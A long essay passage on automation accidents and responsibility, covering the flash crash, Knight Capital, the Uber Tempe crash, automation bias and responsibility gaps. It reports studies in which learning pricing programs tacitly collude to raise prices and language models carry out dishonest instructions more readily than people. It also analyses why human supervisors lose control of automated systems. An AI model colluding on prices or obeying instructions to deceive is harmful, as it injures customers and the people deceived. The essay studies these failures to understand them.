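*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined E-Mini trades from that day and the three days before. It found that the link between high-frequency traders' buying and price changes was the same during the crash as on ordinary days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". This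 fits Perrow's theory well, since a bad rule, nervous buyers and links between markets each contributed to the harm, and most of the programs were doing what their owners had built them to do.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's accident to Power Peg, a piece of code that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

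The code belonged to Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Power Peg contained a counter that stopped it once the customer had all the shares he ordered. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg again.

In late July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the setting was on, seven servers ran the new code, while the eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter.

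Knight had an early warning. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to send orders repeatedly for each customer order it received.

Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. The technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

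Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unintended shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and now had to obtain. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

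Speed explains only part of Knight's failure. A price can collapse in 15 seconds, but Knight's staff had 45 minutes, long enough to discuss the problem. They could not use the time because they did not understand what they saw. This illustrates complexity, one of the two factors in Perrow's theory.

It is less clear that the accident was inevitable. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it, and that Knight could have caught the fault by monitoring the emails or by retesting the old code in 2005. A defender of Perrow can reply that every accident looks preventable afterwards, and that some other check will be missing next time. Knight's history gives this reply some support. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million because it had left test data in use after an exercise. It corrected that fault but did not ask whether its other systems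 could send mistaken orders. Still, if no list of missed precautions could count against the theory, it is hard to test, and regulators cannot use it to predict how often such accidents will happen.

### Neither accident needed machine learning

Neither program needed machine learning to cause harm. Waddell & Reed's program followed a simple rule, selling at a fixed 9% of trading volume. Knight's router ran a piece of old code, and an engineer could have predicted the fault by reading the code on the eighth server.

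These accidents are therefore not evidence that AI is dangerous in a new way, since automation, speed and connections between systems were enough to cause them. By the test of distinctiveness, errors that spread between fast programs can set narrow AI apart from ordinary software only in degree. Maas mentions flash crashes among the known failures of AI systems, and the two cases support what he writes about coupling. They only weakly support his argument about neural networks that nobody can read, because people could read the program in both cases.

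Learning could still make such accidents worse. Investigators eventually found the forgotten code at Knight, but a neural network may have no single faulty line to find. This is plausible, but neither case tests it. There is better evidence for a different effect, in which learning programs adapt to each other and produce a harmful result that nobody programmed.

### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

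Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both keep their prices high, each earns €1,000 a day. A station that undercuts the other earns €1,500 that day, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn €600 a day for three days before prices recover. Over the four days, the undercutter makes €3,300 instead of €4,000. Two owners who see this can keep prices high without speaking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

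Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether programs could learn the same thing by trial and error. They built a simulated market in which sellers set prices again and again. In the discussion-paper version, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues give each seller constant costs and use a standard model of demand, in which the cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for every price p it could charge in every situation s. Here the situation is the set of prices in the previous round. After each round the program updates one entry:

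new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The number α sets how strongly new experience overrides old estimates, and δ sets how much future profit counts. If δ were zero, a program would count only today's profit, and the prospect of a price war tomorrow would not affect its choices. The formula includes neither the rival's interests nor an instruction to cooperate.

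Without communicating, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, the level at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone. When one cut its price, the other cut too for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high level. Calvano and colleagues found the same with unequal costs, other numbers of sellers and various kinds of uncertainty.

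A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues suggests that something similar happens outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises the study as finding that profit margins rose in places with two competing stations after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. We would expect this if the programs adapt to each other, and it counts against the simpler explanation that software just helps a station run its business better. But margins alone are not enough to work out how the programs kept prices up, and stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins.

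Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute the explanation more than the result. They repeated the simulation and again got high prices and apparent retaliation. They then switched learning off and tested the finished programs. The retaliation deterred only price cuts that no profit-seeking seller would choose. Other cuts would have been profitable, but the programs never tried them. If this is right, prices stayed high more because the programs had not discovered profitable cuts than because the threat of retaliation held them in line, as it would in a cartel.

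High prices can also come from a statistical mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that fit a simple model of demand to their sales data and charge the price the model recommends. If each model ignores the rival firm and both firms raise prices in the same week, neither loses many customers, so each model estimates that price hardly affects demand. The paper finds conditions under which such firms end up with high prices without threats or punishment. But it also cites two 2026 studies in which firms that experimented with prices independently ended up with competitive prices. In those studies, prices stayed high only if something linked the firms, such as experimenting at the same time or copying each other.

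How fast programs learn also matters. Q-learning is slow, partly because a program cannot learn to collude while its rival is still trying prices at random, which does not punish price cuts. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced programs in the same kind of simulated market. In some runs they reached collusive prices much faster, so slow learning may not protect customers for long.

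The simulations are good evidence that learning programs can raise prices without instructions to collude. They don't show how common this is, and most of them have only two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that collusion is harder to sustain among more firms, both in theory and in experiments with people. People also collude tacitly, but learning programs add a new possibility, that their owners neither intend the collusion nor know about it.

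Regulators could try to detect such pricing by audit, but an inspector who does not know a seller's costs may mistake a high price for a competitive one. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulation in which an audit failed in this way. It also points to a possible remedy, which is to show pricing programs what other prices would have earned. In one study it reviews, programs that could see only the profit from the price they had charged ended up with high prices, while those that also had this information ended up with competitive ones. Real sellers rarely have it, although a large online marketplace might be able to estimate it for them.

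### What halts, limits and off switches can do

On 6 May 2010 the exchange's five-second halt worked, but the trading firms' own pauses made matters worse. The halt stopped trading for everyone at once. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt, and that the exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Buyers could therefore return before the price fell further. When a single firm paused, trading continued with one buyer fewer. Each pause was prudent for the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed much of the market, as Maas's warning about safeguards would suggest.

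Maas recommends using varied AI designs so that connected systems do not all fail in the same way. This may help, but in 2010 trading firms' automatic pauses already used different combinations of market signals, and one large fall in prices still triggered many of them together.

Halts also depend on the threshold regulators set. The market-wide circuit breakers in place during the 2010 crash did not trigger. Within weeks, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes. A later rule, which the SEC describes in a 2026 notice, prevents a stock from trading outside a set price band and adds pauses to allow for moves with a real cause. Such a band should prevent most one-cent trades.

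A price band reacts only to prices, but Knight's error was in the number of orders. According to the SEC order, 37 of the 154 stocks involved moved more than 10% in price while Knight did over half the trading in them. A price band might have caught some of those, but could easily have missed the rest. Bands and halts also don't catch pricing programs that collude, because their prices are high and steady.

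A position limit, which caps how much a firm may hold, would have worked much better against Knight's fault. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, so if they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about one second. The screen that staff used to monitor risk did not display the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

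The SEC's rule already required automatic controls. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's systems and concluded that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Position limits would have done little against the flash crash. The high-frequency traders held small positions throughout, and Waddell & Reed was selling to reduce its risk. A minimum price in the firm's selling program would have helped more, because the program would have stopped selling as the market fell.

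Switching the system off is the simplest remedy, and was probably the best one for Knight, which lost about $10 million for each minute the router kept running. Yet the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Stopping it would also have delayed genuine customers' orders, since it handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares, and anyone who stopped it over a false alarm would have had to explain why. The owner of a pricing program has even less reason to switch it off, because the first sign of trouble is higher profit.

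Forty-five minutes was enough time for someone at Knight to cut the router's connection without matching its speed. But that person, with no written guidance and a screen that lagged behind events, first had to decide to stop the router rather than repair it while it ran.

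## Why human supervisors lose control and are blamed for it

Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to stop their order router, but a person supervising a driverless car may have two seconds, after an hour in which the car needed no help. The better the machine works, the less practice its supervisor gets and the less reason she has to pay attention. She may also be the easiest person to prosecute after an accident.

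### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial processes. She observed that designers tend to see the operator as the unreliable part of a plant, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

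People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer tick round a blank clock face and report each time it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more of the jumps after about half an hour. Bainbridge drew on such work to argue that even a motivated operator cannot keep watching effectively for long. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

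A firm often installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, using more information than she can take in. This makes its decisions hard to check, and she can judge only whether they look reasonable.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has happened and she does not yet know what. A ship's officer who has spent twenty years watching an autopilot has hardly ever steered in bad weather, so she is less likely to cope when it fails in a storm than a predecessor who steered by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training. A company that automates to save on staff will be reluctant to make that investment.

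### How large the effects are

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated 50 breast X-rays after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggested ratings were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

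Training people to use AI doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. All of them could consult a chatbot's advice on six written cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice and knew how such systems fail.

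People can also trust a machine too little. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research in which users rejected an accurate system after seeing it make one obvious mistake. The paper also warns that a common remedy, having the system explain its output, can backfire, because a busy doctor who gets a long explanation may simply accept the answer.

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), a study of four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the program arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a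 growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the program.

Other changes may explain part of this drop. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Even with the program's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below their earlier rate without it. That would be odd if lost skill were the only cause. Three months is a short time for specialists with more than 2,000 examinations each to lose an ability. They may instead have lost the habit of searching the whole screen, which would be easier to restore.

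Researchers can measure how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 miles per hour when nothing urgent was happening, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, and longer if they had been holding a phone or tablet. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 180 feet in 2.7 seconds.

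Drivers may still steer badly after they take back the wheel. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most takeover experiments signal the driver to take over. But if a car doesn't detect its own mistake, its supervisor gets no signal and has to notice the danger herself.

### The control problem and the division of work

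In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) call these failings the control problem, by which they mean the tendency of people who supervise a reliable autonomous system to become complacent, rely on it too much or doubt their own judgement when they disagree with it. They argue that the problem gets worse as the system becomes more reliable. A supervisor stays alert when a program makes a mistake every ten minutes, but if it makes one only once a year, she comes to think that checking is a waste of time.

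An older experiment supports part of this. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But people whose only task was watching the engines monitored them well. Competing tasks therefore seem to be part of the cause, and employers can reduce them.

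Accidents can become rarer even as supervision gets worse. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 80, so 20 get through. An improved version makes 50 errors, but the supervisor has relaxed and catches only half, so 25 get through. A later version makes 10 errors and she catches two, so only eight get through, although she now contributes very little. The middle stage is the most dangerous, because the system is good enough for people to trust it but not good enough to work alone.

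Zerilli and colleagues therefore recommend that, with some exceptions, nobody should use such a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the task. Their preferred remedy is to divide the work so that the machine handles the parts it excels at and people handle the parts they do better, instead of watching the machine do everything. In a tax office, a program might process ordinary returns while staff decide the unusual ones, which would keep the staff in practice. However, somebody has to sort the returns, and if the program does it, an unusual return that looks ordinary will never reach a person.

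A Swedish trial of breast screening divided the work in a similar way. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every X-ray, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, a program first scored the X-rays for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the group with the program, and false alarms were about equally common in both groups.

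A high detection rate does not show how many cancers the radiologists missed, so the researchers also counted cancers that came to light between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the group with the program and 1.76 in the other group. The difference may be due to chance, but the new arrangement was at least no worse. The radiologists still looked at every image, and the program only changed how much attention each one received. The Polish study raises the separate question of whether they would read as well if they no longer had the program.

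### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a Volvo with Uber's own driving software, was driving in Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

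The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
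| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
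| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software registers an emergency and waits |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

Whenever its classification of Herzberg changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object, although she was moving across the road the whole time. It also did not allow for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk.

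Uber's engineers built in the one-second wait because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the software registered an emergency, it held back for that second without alerting the driver. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

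Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her final glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. Yet she could react when the car alerted her. About 19 minutes before the impact, the system had signalled that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later.

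The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. This is close to the average takeover time in experiments, but a driver who is already watching the road should be faster than one who first has to look up. The board thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Bainbridge expected attention to fail during this kind of uneventful work. The NTSB reached the same view from later research and called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

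Several of Uber's decisions had made the company more dependent on her attention. Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. It had cameras that could have shown whether drivers were watching the road, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers using their phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

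Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but an independent British test with a dummy also found that the car would avoid the collision or slow down a great deal. After the crash, Uber's and Volvo's engineers solved both the radar problem and the braking problem.

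The NTSB, which by law does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

### Who was prosecuted

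The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide whether to bring charges. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the matter to Maricopa County. She gave no reasons in her one-page letter.

In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street-safety advocates criticized the charge for leaving out her employer and the car's designers. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

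The lawyers disagreed about how much of the fault was Vasquez's. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The defence argued that a crash was only a matter of time with no second employee in the car. Both sides accepted that a television programme was playing on her personal phone, but her lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone was the distraction. If her lawyers were right, Uber's working practices would have contributed to her distraction, but she would still have been looking away from the road.

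### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of people like Vasquez a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the automated system. The operator had only limited control over what happened, but she was nearest to the accident, and her mistake is easier to describe than a series of design decisions.

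One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft and never recovered control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Critics of the Patriot missile system have made a similar argument about crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

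The Tempe case fits the idea only in part. Vasquez could have stopped the car if she had been watching, and Uber had told its drivers not to use phones. Uber also faced some consequences, losing permission to test in Arizona, closing its Tempe operation and paying a settlement. The idea does fit the criminal case, where Uber faced no charge even though it had removed the second employee and switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

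Punishing Vasquez may also have done little to prevent another crash. If long distraction is typical of the job, another driver would be likely to look away eventually. Uber later addressed distraction more directly by putting a second person back in each car and installing a camera system that alerts the driver and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.

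Experiments suggest that ordinary people also tend to blame the driver. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In each story, one driver controlled the car and a second could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one made a mistake, people mainly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both did, as when a car headed for a pedestrian and the person supervising it failed to step in, people blamed the machine less than the person. The paper concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty software and that national safety rules might work better than leaving the matter to juries.

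This could still be fair if the driver had a real chance to prevent the crash. Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested that possibility in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash but still blamed her most, which makes this stronger evidence for Elish's idea than the Tempe prosecution.

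*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared a self-driving car with a car driven by a person. People blamed the self-driving car more for the same mistake, even in situations that were harder for a machine. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Awad and colleagues, who had a person and a machine share one car. People may judge a machine more harshly when it acts alone than when there is also a person to blame. All three experiments used short imaginary stories, though, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence about a company's decisions may judge differently.

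### The remote staff behind robotaxis

Robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, but people elsewhere still help them. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work. His office published their answers in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which criticized all seven for refusing to say how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo has since reported in California filings that its staff intervene about four times per hundred rides in that state.

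Waymo told a senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, too many for one person to watch continuously. The assistants usually respond to a car's requests for information or suggest what it should do, while the software continues to drive. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a separate American team, which deals with crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car. Tesla's remote staff have more direct control and can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

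About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They need a local driving licence but not an American one, which Markey's office regards as a safety risk. Signals between them and the cars take about 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. In 250 milliseconds, a car at 25 miles per hour travels about nine feet. The delay matters a great deal if someone is steering remotely, but much less if an assistant is helping a stationary car with a road sign. Markey's office cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Tesla, for which the delay matters most, gave no figures for it.

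The companies also told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because in January a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after an assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. In its report, the office asks whether the assistant had an American licence and whether the connection was slow. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing is an unlikely explanation. A simpler explanation may be that the car requested help because its software could not determine whether the signals were active, so it had no good basis for rejecting the answer.

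Remote assistance avoids some of the difficulties Vasquez faced. An assistant does not have to watch an uneventful road, because the car requests help when it needs it. Assistants also stay in practice, since California's cars alone needed help about 73 times an hour between July and September. But an assistant first sees each situation when the request arrives, and has to judge it through the car's cameras.

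The arrangement also depends on the car's software detecting when it needs human help. In Austin the car sent a request for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. The software in the Tempe car would probably not have sent one, because it registered no emergency until 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

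## The argument that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does

People who disagreed about how to divide the blame for the Tempe crash between the safety driver and Uber still assumed that somebody was at fault. Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He called this the responsibility gap, and philosophers have disputed it ever since.

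### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where whoever had control over what happened is responsible for it. An operator can learn from the manual what a machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by running it as described. If a flaw makes the machine do something else, the manufacturer is responsible instead. The same holds for a candle, which has no manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

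Learning in use breaks this arrangement, he thinks. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules after delivery, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully predict.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore lack the necessary knowledge of what it will do, and the necessary control over it.
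4. Nobody else has that knowledge and control either.
5. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for what the machine does as a result of its learning.

Matthias does not number his steps, and he leaves the fourth unstated. He applies the argument to a case in which the learning lift controller leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting and his company loses a lot of money. The building's manager only switched the lifts on. The manufacturer can point out that the controller had altered its own parameters since delivery. The manufacturer may even have a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but such a proof does not rule out a long wait for a particular passenger.

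The long wait was not necessarily a defect either. A controller that learns by trial and error will sometimes try something bad, and its maker could not prevent every mistake without also preventing it from learning.

The loss of control comes in degrees. In a conventional program, a programmer can read each line and correct the faulty one. Someone who trains a neural network can only test it, and if the network keeps learning in use, the test results soon go out of date. With genetic programming, in which a simulated evolution produces the software, the maker does not write the program at all. But if control shrinks gradually, one would expect responsibility to do the same, and it is not obvious at what point responsibility reaches zero.

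All of Matthias's examples are narrow systems, so his argument doesn't depend on strong AI. Besides the lift, he discusses a vehicle on Mars that learns which ground is hard to cross, the program that looks for lung cancer cells, and a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. A footnote adds electronic noses that judge the ripeness of bananas. The cancer program fits his argument badly, because its makers deliberately set it to raise false alarms rather than miss a cancer, and so knew what kind of mistake it would make.

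Two of his concessions matter for the later debate. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but sets this aside as a different question. He also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. One could say the same about the executive's missed meeting. Matthias resists this because he expects such cases to multiply as learning machines spread, and he considers it unrealistic to give the machines up. (The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons, drew the opposite conclusion.)

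### Four gaps instead of one

A minister can be responsible for a hospital without being to blame for a death there. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use such differences in the meaning of "responsible" to argue that there are four gaps, one of which Matthias described.

In a culpability gap, people contribute to a wrong but all have a good excuse. For example, a driver might rely on a car's automated system. One company built the car, another supplied the software, and a third trained the part that learns, using data provided by thousands of other drivers. One public agency set the technical standards and another licensed the driver. The car then has an avoidable crash, although nobody involved could have predicted or prevented it alone.

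The moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their actions to each other. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that he is ill based on the output of a diagnostic program. When he asks how she knows, she cannot tell him, because even the program's designers do not fully understand how it separates the sick from the healthy. The diagnosis may be correct and nobody may be to blame, but the patient still has no explanation for it.

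Officials also have a duty to explain themselves to the public, and a public accountability gap arises when they cannot. A citizen who lost a welfare benefit could once ask the case worker who had made the decision. Now the decision may depend on software that a private contractor wrote. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some American states used to allocate benefits.

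The active responsibility gap concerns duties that people have before anything goes wrong. The manager of a software company may not recognise her duty because she sincerely believes that her product makes life more comfortable and that its effect on privacy is not her business. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know that they must obey the laws of war, but lack the training to use the weapon lawfully or the nerve to resist a superior who wants quick results.

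These differences affect which remedies would help. A program that explained its diagnoses would be useful to the doctor, but it would not make the manager care about privacy. An explanation may also come too late. After months of work, engineers can sometimes reconstruct why a car crashed, but that does not mean anyone could have foreseen the crash.

### The problem of many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies and large companies produce the culpability gap even without learning machines. Political theorists call the cause the problem of many hands: so many people contributed to a harm that none of them seems responsible for it. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses a family's claim. One clerk copied a date from an illegible form, another relied on the copy, and a third applied a rule whose author had retired. The family cannot pay its rent, but each clerk can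 truthfully say that he did his job.

Knight Capital's accident also had many contributors, even though its order router did not use machine learning. AI may increase the number of contributors, but that is only a difference of degree between learning machines and other systems.

One can also dispute whether many hands leave a gap at all. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, discusses the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the designers had given the captain no warning lights. On the chapter's account, several people were responsible, and the difficulty is working out how responsible each one was. This is convincing for the ferry, where each of these people had neglected something,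 but less so for the benefits office, where each clerk behaved reasonably. In that case, one would have to blame either nobody or whoever organised the work so badly.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides experimental evidence relevant to active responsibility, from 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves.

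Other participants had a program report die rolls for them. When they had to give it explicit rules, such as which number to report if the die showed two, about three quarters stayed honest. Fewer than one in six stayed honest when they only had to set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, which never required them to tell the program to lie.

In further studies, people gave written instructions to a language model or to another person. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human recipients did. Explicit prohibitions made the models comply less but usually did not stop them altogether.

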